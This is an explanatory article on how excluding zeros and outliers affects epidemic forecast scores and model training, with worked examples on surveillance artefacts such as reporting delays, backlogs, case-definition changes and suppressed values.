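# Excluding zeros and outliers from forecast error and training loss in disease surveillance data

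## Forecasts, errors and filters

Epidemic forecasters predict how many people a disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over the coming days and weeks. They work from surveillance counts, which are the numbers of cases, admissions or deaths that a health authority records for one place and period, such as the hospital admissions with confirmed COVID-19 in Ohio on a certain day. They train models on past counts and score the predictions against later counts.

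Some surveillance counts are wrong. For example, when a laboratory closes over a holiday, the record shows a zero and then a spike. Forecasters who distrust such values sometimes exclude zeros and very large counts when they score forecasts or train models. But some of the zeros are real, and the very large counts include the outbreaks that people want forecasts for.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

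The forecast origin, $t$, is the last period for which the forecaster has a count. The horizon, $h$, is the number of periods ahead, and the target is $y_{t+h}$, the count for that later period. For example, someone who has weekly counts up to week 30 and predicts the count for week 32 is forecasting at a horizon of two weeks. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) lists other targets, including the timing of the peak and the final size of an outbreak. Zeros and outliers matter most when the target is the count for each period.

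A forecast needs something to beat, and the usual opponent is the persistence baseline, which repeats the last observed value at every horizon:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_t .$$

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) includes it in this form as a simple reference for short-term forecasts. It needs no training and is harder to outperform than its simplicity suggests.

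The error of a single forecast is the difference between the prediction and the count. Forecasters average either its absolute value, $|\hat y - y|$, or its square, $(\hat y - y)^2$. The square root of the mean squared error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in units of cases. Held and Meyer compared several methods on weekly counts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland. Over 213 one-week-ahead forecasts, the best method had an RMSE of 1,769 cases and the worst 5,614.

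Held and Meyer point out that squared error rewards a forecaster for predicting the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute error rewards predicting the median. For surveillance counts, the mean and median can be far apart. If weekly counts in an outbreak double from 1 to 512 over ten weeks, their mean is 102.3 and their median is 24.

A few weeks can account for much of the total error. In the same outbreak, the one-week-ahead persistence baseline misses by 1 case, then 2, then 4, doubling each week until it misses by 256. Over these nine forecasts, its mean absolute error is 56.8 cases and its RMSE is 98.5 cases. The last week contributes half of the summed absolute error and three quarters of the summed squared error.

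Most forecasting projects now ask for more than one number per target. A quantile forecast gives, for each of several probabilities, the value that the count will stay below with that probability. The 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% prediction interval. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts from many teams in the United States, asked for a median and eleven prediction intervals, or 23 quantiles in all.

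Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score forecasts of this kind. Their starting point is the interval score of one interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$:

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The first term is the width of the interval, so vague forecasts cost something. The other two are penalties for a count that lands below or above the interval, and they are steeper for intervals that were supposed to be nearly certain. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

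$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Lower is better. The WIS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected value by reporting what they believe.

For example, suppose a forecast has a median of 100 and a single 80% interval from 60 to 150, so that $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the count is 120, the interval score is the width, 90, and the WIS is (0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 90) / 1.5, or 12.7. If the count is 250, it lies 100 above the interval, the interval score is 90 + 10 × 100 = 1,090, and the WIS is (0.5 × 150 + 0.1 × 1,090) / 1.5, or 122.7. The absolute errors of the median in the two cases are 20 and 150.

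Beyond the outermost interval, each further case adds exactly one to the WIS, as it does to the absolute error. The two are equal when the forecast is a single point, as Bracher and colleagues note. Extreme counts therefore affect the WIS less than they affect squared error, but a large miss still raises it substantially. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts that both fell well short of an observed count of 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wider spread, the other with a mean of 80. Their scores, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues restated them in a *Correction* (2022), are 105.3 and 88.9, respectively. The closer forecast has the better WIS, although the other has the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the observed count.

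*EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater signals, calls the WIS the de facto standard in the field. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the WIS with the Hub's eleven intervals and also reports an RMSE computed from the forecast medians.

Because the WIS is in units of cases, forecasters often divide a model's average WIS by that of a baseline. The Hub's baseline was the persistence forecast, with quantiles based on its recent errors. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* compared several models with this baseline across US hospital referral regions. The models improved on the baseline's average WIS by about 20% at best, and by about 10% at the longest horizons. The choice of which observations to average matters a good deal when the margins are that narrow.

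### The mask

All of these measures end in an average over forecasts. Leaving out some of the observed values amounts to giving each target period $t$ a mask $m_t$, equal to 1 if the period stays in and 0 if it drops out:

$$\text{filtered error} = \frac{\sum_t m_t \times \text{error}_t}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

The error can be the absolute error, the squared error or the WIS. The filtered RMSE is the square root of the filtered mean squared error. The denominator is the number of periods that remain after filtering. Dividing by the total number of periods would count every period where the mask is 0 as a perfect forecast.

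If a forecaster masks the week with 512 cases in the doubling outbreak, the persistence baseline's mean absolute error falls from 56.8 to 31.9 and its RMSE from 98.5 to 52.3, even though its forecasts are unchanged.

An average like this, computed after some observed values have gone, is a filtered metric. The same mask can also sit in training. To train a model is to look for parameters $\theta$ that make its average loss on past data small, and a filtered loss is

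$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_t m_t \,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_t\big)}{\sum_t m_t},$$

where $x_t$ stands for the earlier counts that the model $f_\theta$ receives as input and $\ell$ for the loss on one target. A week with a mask of 0 contributes nothing to this sum whatever the model predicts, so it has no influence on the choice of parameters as a target. It may still have some as an input. Unless the forecaster removes the 512 there too, it remains among the recent counts from which the model predicts week eleven.

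The effect of filtering outliers depends heavily on whether they are excluded from the error metric, the training loss or both. Filtering only the metric changes the scores but not the forecasts. Filtering only the loss changes the forecasts, and an ordinary metric still measures their error in the weeks left out of training. If both are filtered, the model is not trained to fit those weeks and the filtered metric does not measure its error on them. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026), a benchmark for epidemic forecasting, offers a filtered loss as a training option and reports filtered metrics alongside the ordinary ones, which at least lets readers compare them.

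The formula does not specify when $m_t$ should be 0. One option is a filter by value, which drops observations based on their size, for example all zeros or all values above some limit. It requires only the series itself, and a few lines of code can apply it to hundreds of regions at once. Two people who use the same rule on the same data will drop the same weeks.

A filter by reporting record excludes values based on how they were reported. It might drop a week in which half of the hospitals sent no report, a day on which the authority announced that it was adding a backlog of old cases, or a published count that was later revised by a large amount. This takes more work than filtering by value, and many data sources do not keep the necessary history, but it can separate values that a filter by value cannot.

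A true zero is a zero recorded when no event occurred, such as in a week without measles in a small county. A false zero is a zero recorded when events did occur but their reports were late, missing or withheld, so it is an artefact of the reporting process. Both look the same in the data file, so a filter that drops every zero removes both. A filter based on reporting records would keep the county's week without measles and drop a week in which its office sent no report, provided that someone had noted the missing report.

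### The interquartile-range rule

Among filters by value, the interquartile-range rule is the most familiar for large values. It uses the first quartile $Q_1$, below which a quarter of the values lie, and the third quartile $Q_3$, below which three quarters lie. The interquartile range, IQR, is $Q_3 - Q_1$. The rule drops any value below $Q_1 - 1.5 \times IQR$ or above $Q_3 + 1.5 \times IQR$.

The rule comes from the boxplot, a chart that the statistician John Tukey devised for a first look at data. Tukey did not offer the rule as a test for bad values. Gang, Lin and Tong (2025) note in *Unifying Boxplots* that he called points beyond the limits "outside", and those more than three interquartile ranges from the quartiles "far out", but did not label either group as outliers, an interpretation that came later.

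The rule excludes few values when the data follow a normal distribution. The quartiles then lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the interquartile range is 1.349 standard deviations and the limits are 2.70 standard deviations from the mean. About 0.35% of values lie beyond each limit, or 0.7% in total. Lyu and colleagues give this figure for their own filter, provided the distribution is roughly normal.

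Short series lose somewhat more than that. *An Asymmetrically Modified Boxplot for Exploratory Data Analysis*, by Walker and Chakraborti, reports simulations in which the rule flagged 4.2% of values in normal samples of ten and 1.0% in samples of a hundred, though none of the values were errors.

Surveillance counts are rarely close to normally distributed. They cannot fall below zero, they stay low for long stretches, and they occasionally rise very high. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count is normal, fits them better. If the median is 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, about two thirds of the values lie between 37 and 272, with a long tail to the right. The quartiles are 51 and 196, so the interquartile range is 145 and the upper limit is about 414. Some 7.8% of values exceed that limit, eleven times the share for normal data.

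The lower limit is 51 − 218, which is negative, so no count can fall below it and the two-sided rule drops only high counts. The lower limit is negative whenever $Q_3$ is more than 1.67 times $Q_1$, and for most epidemics the ratio is far larger. The rule then never removes a zero, so forecasters who want to exclude zeros need a separate rule.

The effect gets stronger as the data become more variable. In the table, the median stays at 100 and only the log standard deviation changes. The last column gives the share of all cases that fall in the dropped periods.

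| Log standard deviation | Quartiles | Upper limit | Values dropped | Cases in dropped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 and 140 | 243 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 51 and 196 | 414 | 7.8% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 36 and 275 | 633 | 10.9% | 61% |

In the bottom row, the rule discards about one period in nine, and those periods contain well over half of the cases. The discarded values all come from the same distribution as the rest, so none of them is an error.

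Statisticians have long known about this. Walker and Chakraborti examine another skewed distribution, the chi-squared with one degree of freedom, and find 7.57% of it above the upper limit and nothing below the lower one. *A Review and Comparison of Methods for Detecting Outliers* simulated lognormal data with increasing spread and found that more values were flagged on the right as skewness grew. *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions* proposes limits that take skewness into account. Walker and Chakraborti do too, and their version flags 1.65% of chi-squared values in samples of a thousand, compared with 7.5% under the standard rule. Such adjustments would keep many real counts in the data, but they still filter by value.

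A growing outbreak raises a further difficulty because its counts are not drawn from one fixed distribution. In the doubling series from 1 to 512, the quartiles are 5 and 112 under the definition that Gang and colleagues use, the default in the statistical software R. The interquartile range is 107, and the upper limit is 112 + 1.5 × 107 = 272.5. The rule drops only the last of the ten weeks, but that week holds just over half of the outbreak's cases (512 of 1,023). Another common definition puts the quartiles at 4 and 128 and the limit at 314, which excludes the same week.

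If the outbreak doubles once more, to 1,024 cases, the limit rises only to 471, and the rule drops two of the eleven weeks, which contain three quarters of all cases. If the outbreak instead peaks at 512 and then halves every week back down to 1, the many small counts during the decline lower the limit to 234. The rule then drops the peak and the weeks on either side of it, which had 256 cases each. The first of those two weeks had passed the rule while the outbreak was still growing. It is now excluded because later counts lowered the limit, even though its own count was never revised. A forecaster who uses this rule therefore also has to decide whether to take the quartiles from the whole history, from a recent window, or from one region or many.

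Zeros also interfere with the rule. If more than three quarters of the weeks in a series have zero cases, both quartiles and both limits are zero, so the rule drops every week with any cases. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by taking the quartiles from the nonzero values only.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the counts are right. Suppose that 512 people fell ill in the tenth week of the doubling outbreak, or that only 200 did and the other 312 were older cases that a laboratory reported late. The series is the same either way, and the rule drops the same week. This removes half of the outbreak from the average if all 512 people fell ill that week, but removes an artefact if 312 of them were late reports. To know which happened, one has to check what the dropped count consisted of.

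## Why surveillance counts contain zeros and extreme values

A case is counted only after someone falls ill, seeks care and gets a diagnosis, a laboratory or clinic reports it, and a health authority adds it to a total. A change at any of the steps after illness can alter the count without any change in the disease. Most of these changes produce a recognisable pattern in the series, but distinguishing them from a real rise or fall often requires other evidence.

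### Weekends and holidays

The most regular faults follow the calendar. Clinics and laboratories do less at weekends, so daily counts dip for a day or two each week and then recover. Villanueva, Conesa and colleagues (2024), in *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases*, measured the effect in European countries between September and November 2020, using the database of the World Health Organization (WHO). They divided the new cases on each day, $n(t)$, by the average of the seven days centred on it:

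$$w(t) = \frac{n(t)}{\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=t-3}^{t+3} n(i)}.$$

They then averaged these ratios for each day of the week. A ratio of 1 means that the weekday makes no difference. For Europe as a whole, the ratios for Monday and Tuesday were roughly 20% below 1, because the database records cases by report date and weekend cases are reported late. In Switzerland, the low days were Sunday and Monday. The gap between a country's highest and lowest weekday ratios did not depend on its population, which suggests that the gap comes from office routine.

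A drop in counts that recurs every Monday and disappears by Wednesday does not reflect a real fall in infections, and a few weeks of data are enough to recognise it. The drop does not appear in weekly totals.

Holidays are harder to handle because they are rarer. Villanueva and colleagues found gaps of a day or two in several countries, usually at a holiday. When a single day was missing, its cases were added to the next day's count. If a region has 100 cases a day and its office closes on a Monday, the daily series runs 100, 0, 200, 100, and the weekly total is still 700. But if the office closes on the last day of the reporting week, the totals for that week and the next are 600 and 800, so weekly cases appear to rise by a third.

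Long holidays also lead people to put off tests and meet different people. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, describe a model that worked from daily counts and predicted far too few German cases in January 2021, then far too many. They suspect that irregular reporting around Christmas partly caused these errors. In early January, all of their models also predicted that German deaths would fall two to three weeks earlier than they did. Case counts alone cannot show how much of a Christmas dip is real, but data on tests and hospital admissions can help.

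The same holiday can produce an unusually low case count and an unusually high percentage of medical visits for flu-like illness. *Pancasting* (Brooks, 2020), a dissertation on forecasting from provisional data, shows that this percentage is higher in US holiday weeks than the neighbouring weeks would suggest. A likely reason is that patients postpone routine visits, which reduces the total number of visits.

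### Delay

Reports take time even when every office is open. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated that cases in China's first wave were reported an average of 8.6 days after first symptoms, and that 5% took more than 15.7 days.

The effect of reporting delays depends on which date the authority assigns to a case. If it uses the day symptoms began, the most recent two weeks are always incomplete and the last few days are nearly empty. The series then seems to end in a decline, and in a small place it may end in zeros. If the authority uses the day of the report, this false decline doesn't appear, but each count covers people who fell ill about a week earlier, so counts can keep rising for several days after an epidemic has started to shrink.

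Forecasters can tell a false decline from a real one by saving each published version of the data and comparing them. If the latest week's count has always risen by about half after publication, it will probably do so again. Brooks fitted models to US influenza data to predict these revisions. Brooks also found that testing a forecasting method on final data makes it look better than it would have been with the incomplete counts available at the time.

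### Late batches and corrections

When a batch of reports arrives late, an authority can add the cases to the day they arrive or to the day they belong to. The first choice leaves a zero followed by a spike, as with the holiday gaps. The second replaces the zero with a revised count.

Germany provides an example of the second. The data available at the time showed no COVID-19 cases or deaths there on 12 October 2020, but Bosse and colleagues report that 2,467 cases and 6 deaths later appeared under that date. It was the only revision in their study that visibly changed the weekly data. The original zero was false, and it was easy to suspect because Germany was reporting thousands of cases a day. A filter that drops zeros would exclude that day from the original data but keep it in the revised data.

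A batch of late reports filed under the day of arrival is easy to recognise if it left an obvious gap in the earlier counts. In the 100, 0, 200, 100 series, the zero and the spike average out to the usual level. But if a laboratory holds back a few reports a day for months and then sends them all at once, the earlier shortfall may be too small to notice, and only the spike stands out. An announcement from the authority or, better, the dates on which the patients fell ill will show whether the spike is a backlog.

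Corrections can also remove cases, for instance when an authority finds that it counted some people twice. Many datasets report cumulative totals, and users calculate new cases by subtraction. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) calculated weekly counts by subtracting each Saturday's total from the next. If an authority removes more old cases than it adds new ones, the calculated count is negative.

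Smaller corrections are harder to see. In February 2020, *Sudden surge* (2020), in The Straits Times, put the cumulative total for Hubei, the Chinese province where COVID-19 first spread, at 48,206. The next day WHO (2020) listed 4,823 new cases there, but its cumulative figures add up to 51,986, an increase of only 3,780. Evidently, 1,043 earlier cases had been removed from the total. If Hubei had recorded only 500 new cases that day, subtraction would have given −543, an obvious error. Instead, it gives a plausible count that is 22% too low, and readers can detect the correction only if they also have the daily figure.

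### Changed case definitions

The missing 1,043 cases all belonged to a category that Hubei had introduced a day earlier. Hubei's daily count was 2,097 on 10 February, 1,638 on 11 February and 14,840 on 12 February, about nine times as many as the day before.

WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) explains that 13,332 of these cases were "clinically diagnosed", meaning doctors had identified them from symptoms and chest scans without the positive laboratory test that the previous definition required. The other 1,508 were laboratory-confirmed, slightly fewer than the day before. WHO left the clinically diagnosed cases out of its own count for consistency, and asked China when in the outbreak they had occurred and whether some were suspected cases that officials had reclassified.

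The published breakdown shows what happened in this instance, but other changes of definition leave no obvious jump. China issued seven versions of its case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. Tsang and colleagues estimated their effect with a model of exponential growth in which the growth rate changes with the lockdown of 23 January and each broader definition multiplies the share of infections that doctors detect. They estimated that this share rose by a factor of 7.1 with the second version, 2.8 with the fourth and 4.2 with the fifth. They also estimated that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (95% credible interval 161,000 to 359,000), instead of the 55,508 it reported, if it had used the fifth definition from the start and had enough tests.

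*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, which studied the same period, found no abrupt changes in the daily counts when the other versions came out, and regarded those revisions as relatively minor. The two findings can be reconciled because cases were growing fast in January, and Tsang and colleagues allowed for doctors applying a new definition to patients who had fallen ill up to ten days earlier. Even a sevenfold increase in detection can look like faster growth if it is spread over ten days of a growing epidemic. Tsang and colleagues' estimates depend on the assumption that infections grew exponentially. If the estimates are roughly right, a forecaster who took the January counts at face value would have overestimated how fast the disease was spreading, and a filter for outliers would not have helped.

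A lasting change in case definition shifts counts to a new level instead of causing a brief spike. In January 2022, the United States changed how it counts Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. States with high incidence could now report cases on laboratory evidence alone, without the clinical information previously required. Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, reported 62,551 cases that year, 68.5% above the annual average of 37,118 for 2017–2019.

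They attribute the increase mainly to the way cases were counted, and their data contain several signs of this:

- Cases rose by 72.9% in the high-incidence states and by 10.0% elsewhere, where officials still needed clinical information. In Massachusetts, which had previously adopted its own methods to reduce the workload, cases went from 144 to 5,052.
- Incidence rose by 11.5% among children aged 5 to 9 but more than doubled among people aged 75 to 79. Older people may get more tests, and a test can also detect antibodies from an old infection.
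- The share of cases with a known date of first symptoms fell from 67.8% to 4.8%. By the dates of tests and reports, the summer peak came two weeks later than by first symptoms, which fits the time that the body needs to produce antibodies.

A bad year for ticks would not explain this combination, though it could have contributed. Kugeler and colleagues caution that the new counts cannot be compared in detail with the old ones.

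Counts have stayed at the higher level, and states now report more than 80,000 cases a year, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's page *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data*. An interquartile-range rule that flagged 2022 as an outlier in a state like Massachusetts would keep flagging later years until there were enough of them to move the quartiles. Forecasters who excluded the flagged years would discard the only data collected under the same case definition as the counts they now have to forecast.

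### Changes in testing and in who must report

Reported cases can fall because fewer people get tested, even if the definition of a case stays the same. On 11 November 2020, Germany adopted stricter criteria for COVID-19 tests. Reported cases had been rising but began to fall that month. The government had also announced a partial lockdown on 2 November. Both measures would reduce the count, so the count alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Bosse and colleagues found that human forecasters adjusted to the new trend faster than the models did, possibly because the forecasters knew about both measures.

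The number of tests and the share that are positive can help distinguish a fall in infections from a narrowing of testing. If infections stay constant and only the people most likely to be infected are tested, the number of tests falls and the positive share rises. If infections fall and the testing criteria stay the same, the positive share falls. In Germany both may have happened at once, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Home tests add to the difficulty because many results never reach an authority. Lopez and colleagues list them among the reasons why the meaning of a reported case varied over time and between US states. Reported counts can also rise because diagnosis improves. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating effects of intervention measures on COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan*, warn that estimates of how the disease spread can be biased if they ignore such improvements.

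A change in who must report can have a similar effect. US hospitals had to report COVID-19 data daily during the public health emergency, which expired on 11 May 2023. They then had to report fewer items, less often, until 30 April 2024 (CDC, 2023). After that, reporting was voluntary. If 100 hospitals each admit five patients a week and 40 of them stop reporting, the reported weekly total drops from 500 to 300 although admissions have not changed.

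The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a weekly dataset, *COVID-19 Reported Patient Impact and Hospital Capacity by Facility*, that lets users count the hospitals that reported. Next to each sum, a "coverage" field gives the number of times the hospital reported that item that week. A hospital with ten admissions from seven daily reports has the same sum as one with ten admissions from two, but the second hospital was probably much busier. HHS does not fill in the missing days, so users who ignore the coverage field will treat both weeks alike.

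### Suppressed and missing values

The same dataset also contains the extreme value −999,999, which HHS substitutes for any sum or average below four. Agencies often withhold small counts because someone might use them to identify a patient. The dataset's description makes no exception for zeros, so the code can stand for zero or any other value below four.

Suppose a state has 50 small hospitals with two admissions each, for a true total of 100. Adding up the column as it stands gives almost −50 million, which is obviously wrong. Replacing the code with zero gives a total of zero, a false zero that looks plausible. Someone who knows the rule can say that the total lies between 0 and 150.

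Dropping the suppressed weeks causes a different error. If a hospital admits 2, 3, 5, 2 and 6 patients in successive weeks, its weekly average is 3.6. HHS would publish only the 5 and the 6, which average 5.5. The hospital looks busier than it is because HHS suppresses small counts. In effect, the agency has filtered the data by value before the forecaster sees them.

Other zeros represent missing data. Villanueva and colleagues excluded Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Cyprus because their data had long runs of empty entries. Good tables distinguish missing data from a count of zero. In the Lyme disease table of Kugeler and colleagues, Oklahoma has a 0 because it collected reports and counted no cases, while Hawaii has "NR", for "not reportable", because it did not require reports. A program that converts every non-numeric entry to zero erases this distinction.

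Whole national series can also stop. When the US government shut down in October 2025, CDC suspended much of its reporting. Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season* noted that the latest weekly influenza report covered the week ending 20 September. CDC had resumed that report by mid-November, but Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025) found that CDC's wastewater data had not changed since before the shutdown. Figures on whooping cough outbreaks dated from June, so that gap began well before the shutdown. The measles tracker stayed current throughout. During an earlier shutdown, CIDRAP's *Suspension of CDC flu tracking raises concern* (2013) noted that the influenza report was missing for the second week in a row.

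A lapse of this kind leaves a blank. The forecaster's software may fill it with a zero, which makes influenza seem to disappear, or repeat the last value, which makes influenza seem to hold steady and the persistence baseline appear perfect. State data can reveal the gap, because many states run their own systems. News From The States reported that Texas continued to update most of its figures in 2025, although it no longer received federal information on new deaths from COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus.

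The gap in the influenza data was temporary. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025) now covers the week ending 25 October, in the middle of the shutdown. Between 0.5% and 1.2% of laboratory tests that week were positive, depending on the region. Filling the week with a zero would have done little harm only because influenza was rare then, and doing the same in January could have erased the peak of the season.

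### Real zeros and real outbreaks

Many zeros are correct. Mississippi reported three cases of Lyme disease in 2022, so at least 49 of its 52 weeks had none. Oklahoma reported no cases that year, which is also credible because neighbouring Arkansas reported two and Kansas nine.

How surprising a zero is depends on the usual level. If cases occur independently of one another and average $\mu$ per week, the number in a given week follows a Poisson distribution and the probability of a zero is

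$$P(0) = e^{-\mu}.$$

With an average of half a case a week, 61% of weeks have none. With an average of five, fewer than 1% do. But infectious diseases spread from person to person, so cases cluster, and quiet weeks are more common than this formula implies. The negative binomial distribution allows for clustering through a second parameter, $k$, which is smaller when cases cluster more:

$$P(0) = \left(1 + \frac{\mu}{k}\right)^{-k}.$$

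With an average of five cases a week and a $k$ of 0.5, 30% of weeks have no cases. Whether a zero looks suspicious therefore depends on how the disease spreads as well as how common it is.

Real outbreaks produce counts far outside the range that recent history would suggest. When the Omicron variant of COVID-19 arrived in the US in December 2021, for example, case counts were high because a great many people were infected. Lopez and colleagues examined the last case forecasts that CDC published before it stopped posting them that month. The reported counts fell outside the combined forecast's 95% prediction intervals in most locations, at every horizon from one to four weeks.

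A count can also be ordinary in size but unusual for the date. *The CDC stays quiet on flu* (Goodman, 2026) reports that influenza reached the United States weeks earlier than expected in autumn 2026. A rule that compares each week with the same week in previous years could flag the early rise as an error. However, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) described activity as still increasing in the week ending 21 November, when a reporting backlog would normally have cleared.

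Persistence of this sort is good evidence for a real outbreak, as is agreement between sources with separate reporting systems. When cases rise because more people are infected, hospital admissions usually follow, then deaths, and neighbouring regions often see a rise too. A batch of old results from one laboratory raises the case count without any of these other increases.

### When a surge causes the fault

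Forecasts are due every week, so forecasters cannot wait to see whether a high count persists. Suppose a region reports 100, 110 and then 400 cases in successive weeks. The next count may be about 120 if the 400 includes a backlog, or more than 1,000 if a new variant has arrived. A forecaster cannot tell which from these three numbers alone, yet a good forecast would be most useful in the first week of an explosive wave. The share of tests that are positive and the dates on which patients fell ill may already be available to help, but admissions and deaths come too late.

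A surge can also create a backlog. Suppose laboratories can confirm at most 1,500 cases a day. An outbreak grows past that limit and then declines, while unconfirmed cases wait in a queue. On the eighth day the health authority starts accepting doctors' diagnoses without a test, and it adds the whole queue to that day's count.

| Day | New cases | Recorded cases | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
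| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 7 | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 250 | 2,250 | 0 |

Both columns of cases add up to 11,250, so every case is eventually recorded. But the highest recorded count falls on the day with the fewest new cases, and the real peak on day 4 doesn't show up in the recorded counts. The recorded values for days 3 to 7 are all wrong, though they look normal. A filter that drops day 8 as an outlier removes 2,250 real patients and leaves those five errors in place.

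Hubei used a clinical case definition for one week because it did not have enough laboratory capacity, according to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*. *The Transmission, Infection Prevention, and Control during the COVID-19 Pandemic in China* attributes the jump in cases in Wuhan, the provincial capital, mainly to the earlier backlog and to infected people without typical symptoms.

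There is good evidence that most of these people did have COVID-19. *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases* examined 29,886 confirmed and 21,960 clinically diagnosed cases in Wuhan up to 24 February. The two groups had similar age distributions and epidemic curves. The clinically diagnosed patients were less often severely ill, and 1.2% of them died, compared with 5.2% of the confirmed patients. Some may have had another kind of pneumonia, but an unrelated illness would be unlikely to rise and fall in step with the epidemic.

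The same study estimated the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. The estimate fell below 1 on 6 February for confirmed cases and on 8 February for clinically diagnosed cases. The epidemic in Wuhan was therefore already shrinking by 12 February, when Hubei's count rose ninefold.

Most of the 14,840 people counted were really ill, but many had fallen ill earlier. Keeping the value as it stands gives a model a surge that did not happen, and deleting it removes thousands of patients from an epidemic whose earlier counts were already too low. It is better to move the cases to the days they belong to, which requires the dates that WHO asked for.

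### What the number alone can show

A negative count, such as −999,999 admissions, is always an artefact. A zero may be a true count, and without further evidence one can only estimate the probability that it is an artefact.

Suppose that a share $q$ of weekly reports gets lost and that the data file shows a zero for each of them. Suppose also that losses have nothing to do with the number of cases. The probability that a recorded zero is false is then

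$$P(\text{false} \mid 0) = \frac{q\,(1-P(0))}{q + (1-q)\,P(0)}.$$

The numerator covers weeks when there were cases but the report was lost, and the denominator covers every recorded zero. If 2% of reports are lost, we get the following results.

| Average cases per week | Weeks with no cases | Recorded zeros that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, independent | 61% | 1% |
| 2, independent | 14% | 11% |
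| 5, independent | 0.7% | 75% |
| 5, clustered ($k$ = 0.5) | 30% | 4% |

A rule that drops every zero would be right about three out of four zeros in the third row but wrong about 99 out of 100 in the first. The last two rows have the same average, but the rule is mostly right in one and almost always wrong in the other. In a country with thousands of cases a day, like Germany in October 2020, practically every zero is false.

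For large counts, the corresponding calculation would need the probabilities of an outbreak and a backlog of that size. Both events are rare, so a few years of data from one region contain too few examples to estimate either probability. Past frequencies also may not apply after a new variant or case definition. A count's size can therefore justify a closer look, but size alone cannot show whether or when the cases occurred. In Hubei, determining this required breaking down the count by type of diagnosis.

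## Repairing or modelling bad values

Forecasters can correct an artefact before using it, or keep it and model how it might have arisen, instead of deleting it. Either way, they have to assume something about how reporting works, and if the assumption is wrong, the result can be worse than the raw data.

### Weekly totals and weekday weights

The simplest repair is to add up each week's daily counts, which removes weekday dips and any gap that an office fills within the same week. However, weekly totals show changes more slowly. If daily cases double from 100 to 200 on a Thursday, the total for that Monday-to-Sunday week is 3 × 100 + 4 × 200 = 1,100, only 57% above the previous week's 700. Weekly totals also do not correct for a backlog that built up over months.

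Forecasters who want to keep daily counts can divide out the weekday pattern. Villanueva and colleagues used the average weekday ratios from the previous section as weights, $W_d$. The corrected count is

$$C(t) = \frac{n(t)}{W_d}.$$

If Mondays have a weight of 0.8, then 80 cases on a Monday become 100.

To test the correction, they fitted an S-shaped growth curve to two weeks of raw or corrected counts from each country and extended it for three weeks. The correction improved the average forecast across Europe, especially in the first week. Typical errors were around 20% at one week and 25–40% at two to three weeks. Forecasts improved greatly for Spain and the Czech Republic but barely changed for the Netherlands. The correction made forecasts worse only for Finland, where weekday ratios varied so much from week to week that an average weight was a poor estimate for any particular Monday.

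Weights also go out of date. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* found that weekday effects in reported cases in a Massachusetts county shrank as restrictions eased. If an office starts to process its Monday reports on time but a forecaster still divides Monday counts by 0.8, a true count of 100 becomes 125, creating a false rise every Monday. One remedy is to estimate the weights together with the spread of the disease. However, *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) does not estimate them jointly in its model of separate age groups, partly because a change in reporting might appear as a change in transmission in a joint estimate.

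Dividing a zero by a weight cannot repair it, because the result is still zero. For one-day holiday gaps, Villanueva and colleagues instead moved the extra cases from the following day back to the holiday. They did not trust this correction enough to forecast the holidays.

### Moving a backlog to the right dates

The same idea works for larger backlogs, and is easy to apply if the authority publishes the date of each case or death. The Center for Systems Science and Engineering (CSSE) at Johns Hopkins University compiled the US death counts that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used for scoring. According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, CSSE tried to move large backlogs to earlier dates when it knew the correct ones, but some anomalies remained in the final data.

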